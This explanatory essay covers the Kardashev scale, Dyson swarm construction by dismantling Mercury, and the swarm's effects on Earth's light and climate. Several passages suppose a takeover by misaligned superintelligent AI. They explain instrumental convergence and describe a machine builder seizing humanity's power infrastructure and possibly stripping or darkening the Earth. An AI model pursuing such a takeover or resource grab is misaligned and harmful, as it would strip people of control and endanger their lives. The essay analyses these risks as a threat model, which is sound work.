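# Kardashev type II civilisations and whether a machine intelligence that controlled a star would take human matter

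## What is a Kardashev type II civilisation?

A Kardashev type II civilisation uses power equal to the whole output of a star, which for the Sun is about 4 × 10^26 watts. The term comes from a scale that the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published in 1964, in the early years of the search for radio signals from other civilisations. No known civilisation is anywhere near type II. Humanity uses about one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output.

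For most of its history, the idea was confined to astronomy and science fiction. It has recently appeared in business plans and in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because computing needs power and the Sun is by far the largest source within reach. This raises a question that is not in Kardashev's paper, which is whether a machine that came to control a star would have any reason to take human bodies, the planet people live on, or the sunlight that keeps them alive.

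### Kardashev's three types

In "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations", Kardashev calculated how powerful a radio signal from far away would have to be for the radio telescopes of his day to detect it. That calculation is the main subject of the five-page paper, according to Space.com's *The Kardashev scale*. A civilisation broadcasting at that strength in every direction would need an energy supply far beyond anything on Earth, so Kardashev sorted civilisations by the energy available to them. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) quotes the three definitions from the original paper. Kardashev gave his figures in ergs per second, and ten million of those make one watt. The last column of the table applies a later formula.

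| Type | Kardashev's description | His figure, in watts | Score on Sagan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A technological level close to that of the Earth in 1964 | 4 × 10^12 | 0.66 |
| II | Able to harness the energy its own star radiates | 4 × 10^26 | 2.06 |
| III | In possession of energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4 × 10^37 | 3.16 |

Types II and III would do the transmitting. Type I civilisations, ours included, would listen.

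Type I originally described humanity, or something close to it. Most people who use the scale today define type I differently. The astronomer Carl Sagan set it at 10^16 watts, well above anything humanity had reached, and the physicist Michio Kaku later described a type I civilisation as one that uses all the sunlight striking its planet, which for the Earth is about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Nielsen finds these ideas worthwhile but objects that they are not Kardashev's. By Kardashev's own figure, humanity passed type I some time ago and now uses nearly five times the required power, but it is still far short of Sagan's and Kaku's thresholds.

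The definition of type II is also imprecise. Kardashev defined it by a civilisation's "own star", but stars differ greatly in brightness, and a civilisation that captured all the light from a dim red dwarf might have less than a thousandth of the power available from the Sun. Nielsen prefers to fix the level in watts. That convention is more useful when the star is the Sun, since the two definitions then give the same number.

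Sagan also wanted finer steps. He proposed that 10^16 watts should count as type 1.0, 10^17 watts as type 1.1, 10^18 watts as type 1.2, and so on, so that each tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to the score. Written as a formula, with P for power in watts, the rule is

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

The space magazine Supercluster puts humanity's consumption in 2018 at 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.28. Subtracting 6 leaves 7.28, and dividing by 10 gives K = 0.73. The Sun's 4 × 10^26 watts has a logarithm of 26.60, which gives K = 2.06. (A score of exactly 2 needs only 10^26 watts, a quarter of the Sun's output.)

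Because the scale is logarithmic, the gap between 0.73 and 2.06 is a factor of about 21 trillion in power. In one second the Sun emits as much energy as humanity, at its present rate, would use in some 670,000 years. Global energy use grew by about 2.3 per cent a year in the decade before Nielsen wrote, and growth at that pace would have to continue for roughly 1,350 years to close the gap. This figure is an extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that someone can build the collectors, and a machine intelligence might build them on a very different timetable.

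### Dyson's swarm and its heat

Kardashev gave a "Dyson sphere" as an example of how a civilisation might reach type II. Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had proposed the idea four years earlier while considering how to find civilisations that did not want to communicate, which a radio search would miss. His *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, published in *Science* in 1960, argued that an advanced civilisation would probably convert starlight into far-infrared radiation on a large scale simply by using energy. It proposed looking for that radiation alongside the radio search that had just begun. Dyson called the sphere "a little joke" in a 2008 interview, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

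Dyson had in mind a loose collection of objects, each on its own orbit, but the word "sphere" has misled people, and television and novels have shown a solid shell around the star. A rigid shell would not orbit, so only its own stiffness would hold it up against the star's gravity. It would also be unstable. The star's pulls on the different parts of a uniform shell cancel exactly, so if something nudges the shell off centre, no force brings it back and it can drift until it hits the star. A Dyson swarm avoids both problems. It consists of a very large number of separate collectors that together catch much or all of the star's light. Each collector orbits the star as the Earth orbits the Sun, moving sideways fast enough that it doesn't fall in. Supercluster adds that the collectors would need thrusters to hold their positions, and that one accident could set off a chain of collisions.

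Waste heat is what would give a swarm away. Energy does not vanish when someone uses it. A collector that absorbs sunlight and runs a computer with it ends up with nearly all of that energy as heat, and it has to radiate the heat into space or grow hotter until it melts. From far away, then, a star inside a complete swarm would shine with the same total power as before but at a much lower temperature. The temperature T follows from the star's output L and the swarm's distance r from it:

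T = (L / 4πr²σ)^(1/4)

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^−8 in standard units. For a swarm that catches all the Sun's light at twice the Earth's distance and sheds its heat outwards, the result is about 280 kelvin, or 7 °C. The Sun's surface is near 5,800 kelvin and shines most strongly in visible light, at a wavelength of about half a micrometre. Something at 280 kelvin glows most strongly at around 10 micrometres, deep in the infrared. Moving the collectors further out makes them cooler and shifts the glow to longer wavelengths, but the total power stays the same.

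But dust does the same thing. Sagan and Walker warned in the 1960s that astronomers would find it very difficult to tell such a civilisation from naturally cool objects unless it had some other distinguishing feature, and the searches have proved them right.

No search has confirmed a Dyson swarm. The best-known recent candidates came from Project Hephaistos, which searched about five million stars and in 2024 identified a few red dwarfs with more infrared light than expected. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then examined two of them, D and E, with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the extra light comes from galaxies behind the stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) covers nine candidates and reports significant contamination of the same sort in two more and weaker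 signs of it in several others. Of the nine, only candidate I shows no evidence of contamination. The project's earlier limits on partial swarms were fairly weak, so it could have missed a star with a thin scattering of collectors.

### What the scale leaves out

The main objection to Kardashev's scale is that it measures only power. A high score does not show whether a civilisation is intelligent, what it wants, or whether anyone in it is well off. The same 4 × 10^26 watts could support an immense population living good lives or a single program calculating digits of pi. Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, suggested to Supercluster that members of an advanced civilisation might just sit on a beach with cocktails, rather than use their energy for computing as people suppose.

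Sagan suggested a second scale, based on the amount of information a civilisation holds. Each letter stands for a factor of ten, and he put humanity at H, for about 10^14 bits. In a later paper, Kardashev mentioned the mass of a civilisation's constructions and the volume of its information as well as its power. These schemes don't measure aims or welfare either.

The scale seems to work well for a narrow purpose. Ćirković (2016), who defends it warmly, describes it as a practical way to classify the targets of a search by their impact on the physical environment, which is all an astronomer with an infrared telescope needs. The scale becomes misleading when people read it as a measure of progress, with type II as a stage that any civilisation ought to want to reach. Whether it would be good for humans if something in the solar system became type II depends on who or what is using the power,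 which the scale was not designed to measure.

### From radio astronomy to data centres

Discussions of AI have adopted the ladder reading. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio in the United States, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbiting data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Fortune (2026) quotes more of the filing, in which SpaceX gives growing demand for data from AI as its reason for building the network.

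The FCC approved SpaceX's million-satellite plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026, with conditions. The authorisation lapses unless SpaceX has one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). SpaceX must also file a final plan for dealing with debris before it puts anything above 600 kilometres. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that the permission covers backup and emergency radio links and is not full approval for a million working data centres. The FCC rejected petitions from Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. SpaceX expects to begin deployment as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX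 gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives the peak electrical power of each satellite as 250 kilowatts. A million of them would produce 250 gigawatts, a little over one per cent of what humanity uses now and less than a quadrillionth of the Sun's output. Added to present consumption, that would raise humanity's score on Sagan's formula by less than 0.001, a negligible step towards type II. Launching a million satellites would still be an extraordinary feat, since only about 17,000 are operating today. The plan is relevant here because a large company now names a star's whole output as its goal and intends to use the power for AI.

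### Superintelligence, indifference and two kinds of wanting

*SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) quotes an FCC announcement that mentions demand for "super-intelligence computing". The phrase is vague as marketing, but in the literature on AI risk, a superintelligence is an artificial system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, including engineering and long-range planning. None is known to exist. If one did, and misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals conflict with what people want from them) seized effectively all power from humans, that would be a takeover, and the star's energy would then serve the machines' goals.

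Those goals need not include any ill will. Most of the difficulty comes from the indifferent machine, whose goals give no weight, for or against, to whether humans live. A chess program is indifferent in this sense to whether its opponent enjoys the game, because its calculations don't include the opponent's enjoyment.

Whether an indifferent machine would leave people alone depends on the distinction between final goals and instrumental reasons. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a final goal. Suppose a man buys a train ticket to visit his daughter. Seeing her is his final goal, and he has only an instrumental reason to buy the ticket. If she calls to say that she is already on her way to him, he no longer needs the ticket, although he wants to see her as much as before.

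An indifferent machine has no final goal that concerns people, so any reason it had to take something from them would be instrumental. Philosophers have argued that machines with very different final goals would share many instrumental reasons, above all for getting energy and matter, a claim known as instrumental convergence. The strength of such a reason depends on how useful the thing is and what else could do the same job. The sunlight falling on the Earth, the rock and metal of the planet, and the few dozen kilograms of mostly water in a human body would differ greatly in their usefulness to a machine that controlled a star.

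## How could a machine intelligence capture a star's whole output, and how fast?

To use a star's whole output, a machine would first have to build collectors out of material from planets or asteroids. Whether the Earth is at risk of being used for material depends on how much the machine needs and where else it can get it.

Armstrong and Sandberg, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give the most fully developed design in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They set out to show how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, and found that launching them would take about six hours of the Sun's output. To capture that energy, the civilisation would first need a Dyson swarm, which they propose building by taking the planet Mercury apart.

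### Taking Mercury apart

In the plan, machines on Mercury mine the planet without human labour and launch the material into space with mass drivers, which are electromagnetic tracks that need no rocket fuel. Factories turn the material into collectors, mostly thin mirrors that concentrate sunlight on a heat engine or solar cells. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which lets the mines run faster and send up material for more collectors. The paper assumes that any task a person can perform can also be automated, and that AI and self-copying machines will arrive within the next few millennia.

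Armstrong and Sandberg then put numbers on the loop:

- The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the mines as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet. The rest goes on breaking chemical bonds and processing, or goes to waste.
- Half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors.
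- Turning a load of material into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.

Spreading half of Mercury's mass over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit would give 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

A rough calculation for the first cycle shows how strong the loop is. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, and the first square kilometre of panels yields about 3 gigawatts. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so a tenth of that power lifts 33 kilograms a second. After five years the mines have sent up about five million tonnes, and the usable half makes some 670 square kilometres of collectors. If each cycle multiplied the collector area by 670, six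 cycles would be more than enough to complete the full sphere, which has an area of 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres.

### Why most of the work comes last

Going from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes about 55 doublings. If the builder completes them in 31 years, the swarm doubles every seven months on average, or just under. If that pace were steady, the builder would have only about a millionth of the swarm after 20 years and would add the rest in the next 11. Each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones combined, so the last one adds half the swarm and the last seven add more than 99 per cent.

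The total depends directly on the doubling time:

| Time to double | From one square kilometre to a full swarm | Time taken by the last 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.6 years | 7 months |
| Just under 7 months | 31 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 year | 55 years | 6.6 years |
| 5 years | 276 years | 33 years |

Nobody knows which row would apply to a superintelligence. The five years of processing are a cautious guess and the slowest step in the paper's loop, so factories that made collectors in months could finish much sooner. Starting with a thousand square kilometres of panels would save only ten doublings, or less than six years.

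Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the details are not very important as long as the feedback loop works. That seems right for the size of the first array or the efficiency of the collectors, which change the finishing date by a few years. But it is wrong for anything that limits the growth, such as heat.

### Heat, and the limit on focused sunlight

Most of the power that the swarm beams to Mercury becomes waste heat, which the planet has to radiate away. The pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calculates that Mercury would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to shed the Sun's whole output. This overstates the problem, because taking Mercury apart needs much less power. Pulling all of Mercury's matter away from its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes.

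Waste heat would still be a problem. Suppose the builder spreads the lifting evenly over the last four years and nine-tenths of the power ends up as heat on the planet, which the paper's figures allow. Mercury's surface would then have to reach about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice as hot as the Sun's. The most heat-resistant material that thequantummilkman could find melts at around 4,000 kelvin.

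The builder could keep the surface cooler by working more slowly. The table shows how long a complete dismantling would take if the surface never went above a given temperature. The middle column assumes, as the blog post does, that half the power lifts material and half becomes heat. The last column uses the paper's figure of one-tenth for lifting.

| Highest surface temperature | Half becomes heat | Nine-tenths becomes heat |
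|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,600 years | 122,000 years |
| 2,000 K (Mercury's rock and iron melt) | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K (most of them boil) | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K (the best known materials melt) | 53 years | 480 years |

So the 31-year figure probably fails for a complete dismantling with launch machinery on the surface. thequantummilkman considers some ways around the limit. Storing the heat inside the planet would not work, because at full solar power Mercury would melt completely within hours. A more promising idea is to throw rock a few hundred metres up into the path of a heavy, cup-shaped satellite, which would catch it. Much of the heat would then end up in the satellite, which could radiate it away elsewhere. Nobody seems to have worked this out in detail.

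A second objection, from optics, is easier to answer because it applies only to light that goes straight from the Sun to Mercury. No arrangement of mirrors and lenses can make a target hotter than the light's source. Mirrors could therefore heat Mercury to the temperature of the Sun's surface at most, and at that temperature the planet would be absorbing about 5 × 10^21 watts, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the Sun's output. The last four years of the plan need about thirty times more. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, however, the collectors first convert sunlight into useful work and then beam the energy across space. A laser that runs on solar panels can heat a speck of matter far above the Sun's temperature without breaking any law of physics, because the panels release the rest of the energy as heat somewhere else. The assumed efficiency of one-third allows for the large amount of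 power lost in conversion. The collectors could therefore get the power to Mercury, but it would be difficult to get rid of it afterwards.

### How much matter a swarm needs

The best reply to the heat objection is to dismantle less of the planet by building lighter collectors. Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, and according to McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, this push balances the Sun's gravity on a perfect reflector that weighs 1.53 grams per square metre, some 2,500 times lighter than the collectors in the Mercury plan. An aluminium film 15 nanometres thick still reflects light and weighs only 0.04 grams per square metre, which leaves most of the 1.53 grams for struts and equipment.

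At Mercury's distance, a complete sphere of such reflectors would have a mass of about 6.4 × 10^19 kilograms, which is one five-thousandth of Mercury's mass and less than 3 per cent of the asteroid belt's. With Mercury's surface at 1,000 kelvin, lifting that much material off the planet would take about four to forty years, depending on how much of the power becomes heat. The reflectors only redirect light, and the engines that turn it into power would add mass. Even so, building a lightweight swarm within a few decades looks more plausible than dismantling a whole planet in 31 years.

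*Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) calculates that a heavy swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, with as much mass per square metre of collector as a layer of water a metre deep, would have 47 times the mass of the Earth. The four rocky planets together have only about twice the Earth's mass, so most of the material would have to come from the giant planets. The appendix to *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) reports Dyson's estimate that taking apart and rearranging a planet the size of Jupiter would use 800 years of the Sun's total output, and predicts that construction would take much longer than a thousand years. The heaviest of these swarms has several million times the mass of the thinnest. A builder that wanted only energy would not need the Earth's matter, but one that wanted a very massive swarm might use the Earth and still need far more.

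Getting rid of waste heat would add to what has to be built. A swarm that both caught the light and shed the heat at Mercury's distance would run at about 630 kelvin, too hot for ordinary electronics. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes an alternative in which collectors close to the star send their power, perhaps by laser, to sites further out that use it. Those sites would need huge radiators, and the colder they ran, the larger the radiators would have to be.

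Mercury is about 70 per cent metal, but most of its iron is in the core. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, an undergraduate paper from Edinburgh, gives the crust's composition as about 1 per cent iron, 29 per cent silicon, 10 per cent magnesium and 7 per cent aluminium. Armstrong and Sandberg recognise that the first collectors might have to use less iron. This seems to be a problem of design rather than supply, since thin aluminium makes a good mirror and silicon makes solar cells.

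### Keeping the swarm from destroying itself

The collectors in a finished swarm would move at tens of kilometres a second, so the fragments from one collision could wreck other collectors, and their fragments could wreck more, until only dust remained. Lacki finds that the expected time before a collector is hit is roughly its orbital period divided by the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a full swarm at the Earth's distance with random orbits, the more exact figure is about two months. Once the collisions start, the swarm could be in fragments in little more than two days.

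Lacki thinks a swarm meant to last would have nested circular belts, each tilted slightly from its neighbour, so that any early collisions would be slow. But a dense swarm would not have room to keep all its belts apart. Where belts cross, the collectors in one would have to pass through gaps in the other, so every collector would need steering and navigation. The planets also disturb the belts, and Jupiter alone would ruin an unattended swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand years.

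*Dust to Dust* (2026) discusses this as a serious problem for astronomers who hope to find the ruins of dead civilisations, because an abandoned swarm can't steer or repair itself and so can't escape the cascade. The problem is much less serious for a machine that is still running its swarm. Lacki calculates that sunlight pressure may be enough to correct the orbits in a system like ours without fuel. Upkeep would still use up matter, because sunlight blows the finest debris out of the system and the machine would have to mine replacements.

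Other arrangements might need less attention. McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, shows that even a rigid shell can be stable if it encloses the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other. The Sun has no heavier companion, so this result doesn't apply to it. His 2026 paper considers reflectors that hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting. He finds that a thin layer of them is unstable, but a dense cloud can in principle steady itself because reflectors nearer the star dim the light for those behind. A reflector that drifts outwards therefore gets too little light to stay up and falls back, while one that drifts inwards gets more and rises again.

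### Why Mercury first, and when the Earth?

Mercury is the usual first choice because it is close to the Sun, rich in metal and easy to leave, with no air to slow a launch. Nobody lives there. Smith prefers Mars, mainly because it is easier to reach. A spacecraft must change its speed by 12.58 kilometres a second to enter orbit around Mercury, but by only 2.83 to enter orbit around Mars. Smith's project is smaller, though, with 5.5 billion satellites that would match humanity's present energy use within fifty years, and it relies on people on site and regular supplies from Earth. A self-copying factory would have to make the trip to Mercury only once, and would then get sunlight 23 times stronger than on Mars.

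The Earth is a poor place to get bulk material. Lifting a kilogram clear of its gravity takes about 62 megajoules, seven times as much as on Mercury, and the atmosphere makes launching harder. But starting on the Earth has a large advantage, because a builder could use the existing mines, chip factories and power stations without launching anything. Humanity's present power consumption is about 6,000 times the 3 gigawatts with which the Mercury plan begins. A machine that had seized all of it would start nearly 13 doublings ahead, which would save about seven years at the paper's average pace. Such a builder might expand industry on the Earth as far as it could before moving into space. That expansion would threaten people's land, power and climate long before anyone dismantled the planet.

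The builder could later have two reasons to dismantle the Earth. It might want a heavier swarm than Mercury can supply, or, as Lacki suggests, it might destroy or eject planets because their gravity disturbs the swarm. Dismantling a rocky planet like the Earth takes less energy than ejecting it from the system, while the reverse is true for Jupiter. The planets' gravity seems a weak reason as long as the machine maintains its swarm, because the disturbances build up slowly and steering can cancel them.

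Energy would not stand in the way. The energy needed to pull a planet of mass M and radius R completely apart against its own gravity, if its density is uniform, is

U = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant. With a mass of 5.97 × 10^24 kilograms and a radius of 6,378 kilometres, the Earth's binding energy comes to about 2.2 × 10^32 joules. (The true figure is about a tenth higher, because the Earth's core is denser than its crust.) The Sun emits that much in about a week.

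The Sun emits enough energy in a week to dismantle the Earth, but the work would take far longer because waste heat must escape through the planet's surface. The Earth's binding energy is about 124 times Mercury's, while its surface is only about seven times as large. If the surface were held at 2,000 kelvin and half of the power went into lifting material, the job would take about 15,000 years. A cleverer method might shorten this a great deal, but a builder that wanted quick results would have reason to use smaller bodies first.

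None of this protects people. The builder could kill everyone just by stripping or overheating the Earth's surface, and a swarm that blocked the Earth's sunlight would do harm without touching the planet.

### What physics permits and what anyone can build

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, the search for techniques that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly reach. They admit that the first condition is much easier to check than the second. Known physics does seem to allow a swarm that catches most of the Sun's light. It also seems to allow a low-mass swarm to be built within decades if the builder's factories multiply fast enough. Heat and collisions restrict the swarm's design but do not rule it out.

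Nobody can build one now because we lack a factory that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock, and without it there is no doubling. Such factories exist only as designs. In 1980, NASA had a design for a self-copying factory on the Moon, and Robert Freitas designed a self-copying interstellar probe. The probe's central part would have weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to reproduce, largely because it gathered its fuel so slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg rely more on an example from nature, the acorn, which weighs about a gram and uses sunlight to build a very large structure that produces more acorns. The acorn shows that self-copying machinery is possible, but not how to make a version that uses metal ore in a vacuum.

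Even delivering the first load to Mercury is hard at present. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe launched in 2018, took a route with nine planetary flybys that was planned to last seven years, and it was built to orbit Mercury, not land on it. A superintelligence might solve the design problems much sooner than people could, but it would have to build its first factory with the mines, power stations and rockets that exist at the time, and nearly all of those are on Earth.

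## What would enclosing the Sun do to the Earth and its people?

A Dyson swarm under human control could make every person on Earth richer than any country is now. It could also ruin the planet without anyone intending to, by blocking its sunlight or overheating it. The outcome would depend on who ran the swarm, where the collectors were and where their heat went.

### One person's share of the Sun

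If the Sun's output were divided equally among 8.2 billion people, each would get about 5 × 10^16 watts. That is over a quarter of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, and roughly 2,500 times what all of humanity uses today. One share could light an area nearly as large as all the Earth's land as brightly as the Sun lights the Earth on average. At perfect efficiency, it could bring a thousand-tonne spacecraft to a tenth of the speed of light in under three hours. Even a swarm that caught one per cent of the Sun's light would give each person 25 times what all of humanity uses now.

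Even with this much power, some things would stay scarce, such as coastline and homes on a particular street. People also could not use their shares of the power on Earth. If just four of them did, they would release more heat at the surface than the planet receives from the Sun. Nearly all of the new wealth would have to stay in space, as habitats, factories or computers.

### Who would own the sunlight?

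No law provides for an equal division. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, treats this as an urgent gap. Its *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes how a country or company with a temporary technological lead could take unclaimed resources in the solar system, gain a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty over celestial bodies, but it is unclear which private uses of space resources would break it, and the United States takes a permissive view.

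The essay mainly proposes delay. Governments could ban some uses of space resources for a time, require the approval of several countries before anyone claims them, or agree on rules that take effect only later, for example once the space economy is 1 per cent the size of the Earth's. But the governments and companies concerned don't discuss such rules seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is highly unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

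The United States may already be gaining this lead. In a November 2026 podcast summarised by Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. Parrack expects it to build the capability but not use it. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* includes a slower route, in which one state quietly builds mines and factories in space while its rivals are too busy surviving to invest there. The same discussion questions how much this would achieve, since a superintelligence on the Earth might still defeat whoever held the swarm.

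In the Mercury plan, the swarm doubles on average in just under seven months, so a one-year head start would leave the leader with a little over three times as many collectors as its rival. If both then grew at the same rate until they had claimed all the sunlight, the leader would end up with about three-quarters of it. A rule agreed before the first factory starts would therefore matter far more than one agreed a few years later.

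### Would people choose to dismantle the Sun?

A swarm catches the Sun's light and leaves the star alone. But Jessica Taylor, who writes on AI and philosophy, argued in her 2025 essay "On Eating the Sun" that someone will probably turn at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into machines, fuel and computers within 10,000 years. The Sun contains the great majority of the matter within four light years. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Taylor thought competing powers would take the Sun's matter to get ahead of each other, and a single power would take it too, because it could always rebuild the machines into something else.

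The date is the weakest part of the prediction. The formula used earlier for the Earth, which assumes uniform density, gives the Sun a binding energy of about 2.3 × 10^41 joules, or 19 million years of its output. The true figure is higher because the Sun's matter is concentrated near its centre, although the heat already inside the star would supply about half the energy needed. To finish in 10,000 years, a builder would need something like a thousand times the Sun's present power. It might get this by burning hydrogen faster, but it would then have to shed the heat. Several readers made this objection, and Taylor's essay contains little engineering that answers it.

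Commenters on the essay argued mostly about consent. One reader expected that if people stayed in charge, most would want to keep living on the Earth in their own bodies and having children there, and that groups that wanted this would tend to outlast the others. He thought such a majority would never vote to demolish the planet, and he doubted that it would vote to take apart the Sun. He suggested that people who wanted more matter could go to other stars first, or take a thousandth of the Sun without anyone on the Earth noticing.

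Other readers thought that the Sun's neighbours would eventually sell it. An artificial lamp using less than a billionth of the Sun's output could give the Earth the same daylight, so farmers and painters could carry on as before. One of these readers argued that no culture has ever given up even 99 per cent of its resources for the sake of tradition. Another reader estimated that a delay of two years would put some 200 distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The reply was that nobody is using those galaxies or could reach them for billions of years, so it is odd to call them lost.

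The two sides disagree less about physics than about whether people care for the Sun itself or only for what it does. The reader who expected people to refuse admitted that this empirical claim might be false. There are also options in between. One suggestion was to remove two-thirds of the Sun's mass, leaving a small red star that could burn for trillions of years, and to use mirrors to keep the Earth bright. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) describes another way to save fuel, in which a mirror all round the Sun would send its light back, making the star swell, cool at its centre and burn more slowly. That would suit someone who dislikes waste, but the Earth would have to be inside the mirror or have its own light source.

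### Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit

Collectors outside the Earth's orbit would not affect daylight, because sunlight would reach the Earth first, but the heat they send back would be dangerous. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied a swarm of silicon solar panels and found that the Earth would need artificial temperature control. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters found that a complete swarm outside the Earth's orbit would raise the planet's temperature by 140 kelvin, which would boil the oceans at today's air pressure.

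A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. A complete black sphere just outside the Earth's orbit would have a temperature of about 394 kelvin, and its inner face would shine 1,361 watts of infrared onto every square metre of the Earth, day and night. Sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre over the globe. With the infrared added to the sunlight, the planet would receive five times as much heat as before. Temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat, so a perfectly black planet at the Earth's distance would go from 279 to 417 kelvin, a rise of 138 kelvin.

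Placing the sphere farther from the Sun would reduce the warming, but only gradually. On the same assumptions, a complete sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would warm the planet by 48 kelvin, and one at five times the distance by about 10. To keep the rise under 3 kelvin, the builder would have to put the sphere at nearly ten times the Earth's distance, beyond Saturn, where it would need about a hundred times the area of one at the Earth's orbit.

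Peters compromises by leaving most of the sphere open. His partial swarm orbits at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and, according to pv magazine, covers 22 per cent of the sphere. It turns 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity, or 1.56 × 10^25 watts, and warms the Earth by less than 3 kelvin. Each person's share of that power would be about a hundred times what all of humanity uses now. The panels would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, which is equal to 40 per cent of Mercury's mass and far more silicon than the planet contains. Spread over the swarm, the silicon would form a layer about a fifth of a millimetre thick, roughly as thick as an ordinary solar cell.

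Press accounts of the paper seem to contradict each other. Universe Today reports that a large sphere would make the Earth uninhabitable, while pv magazine reports that a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would not endanger life. Peters says more narrowly in the abstract that only a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit could let life persist, and that people would still have to control the planet's temperature. A temperature rise of under 3 kelvin is safe only compared with a rise of 140, since it is about as much as the global warming that governments are now trying to prevent.

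### Collectors inside the Earth's orbit

The Mercury plan would put its collectors between the Earth and the Sun. From the Earth, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would look like a black disc 45 degrees across, about ninety times the width of the Sun. At around 630 kelvin, it would radiate strongly in the infrared but be too cool to glow visibly, so noon would be as dark as night.

Plants and algae would stop growing because photosynthesis needs visible light, and infrared light of this wavelength carries too little energy per photon to replace it. Solar panels would stop working for the same reason. People could try to grow food under lamps, but a person needs about 120 watts of food energy, and crops typically store around 1 per cent of the light they receive. If the lamps wasted half of their electricity, feeding everyone would take about 2 × 10^14 watts, ten times the power humanity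 now uses. Without outside help, most people would starve once stored food ran out.

They would have little warning, because at its average pace the Mercury plan adds half of the collectors in the last seven months.

### Would the Earth freeze?

People often assume that an Earth without sunlight would freeze, but this confuses light with heat, which a swarm still has to shed. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, gives the balance as

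α + ε = γ + ν

where each letter stands for a fraction of the star's output. The swarm absorbs α from the star and generates ε by other means. It radiates γ as heat and sends away ν in other forms, such as laser beams or radio. A complete swarm that catches all the light and has no other power source has α = 1 and ε = 0. If it beams nothing away, then γ = 1, so it radiates exactly as much as the Sun did. The Earth would still receive 1,361 watts per square metre at the top of its atmosphere, all of it as infrared.

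Using the energy doesn't change this. A swarm in a steady state does no net work in the ordinary sense unless it sends energy out of the system, for example through a radio beacon (Wright 2023, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*).

The ground might still be somewhat colder than it is now. Clouds and snow reflect much less infrared than visible light, so the planet would absorb a larger share of the arriving infrared than it does of sunlight. But water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb much of that infrared high in the air, before it could warm the surface. A proper answer would need a climate model, but a surface temperature near the freezing point of water seems more likely than the frozen-solid planet usually described.

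The Earth would freeze deeply only if the builder stored the energy, exported it or radiated it somewhere else. The table shows how cold the Earth would become if it received less heat. It scales down the present average temperature of 15 °C and ignores changes in clouds, ice and the absorption of infrared.

| Share of the Sun's output that never reaches the Earth's orbit as heat | Average surface temperature |
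|---|---|
| None | 15 °C |
| One-third | −13 °C |
| One-half | −31 °C |
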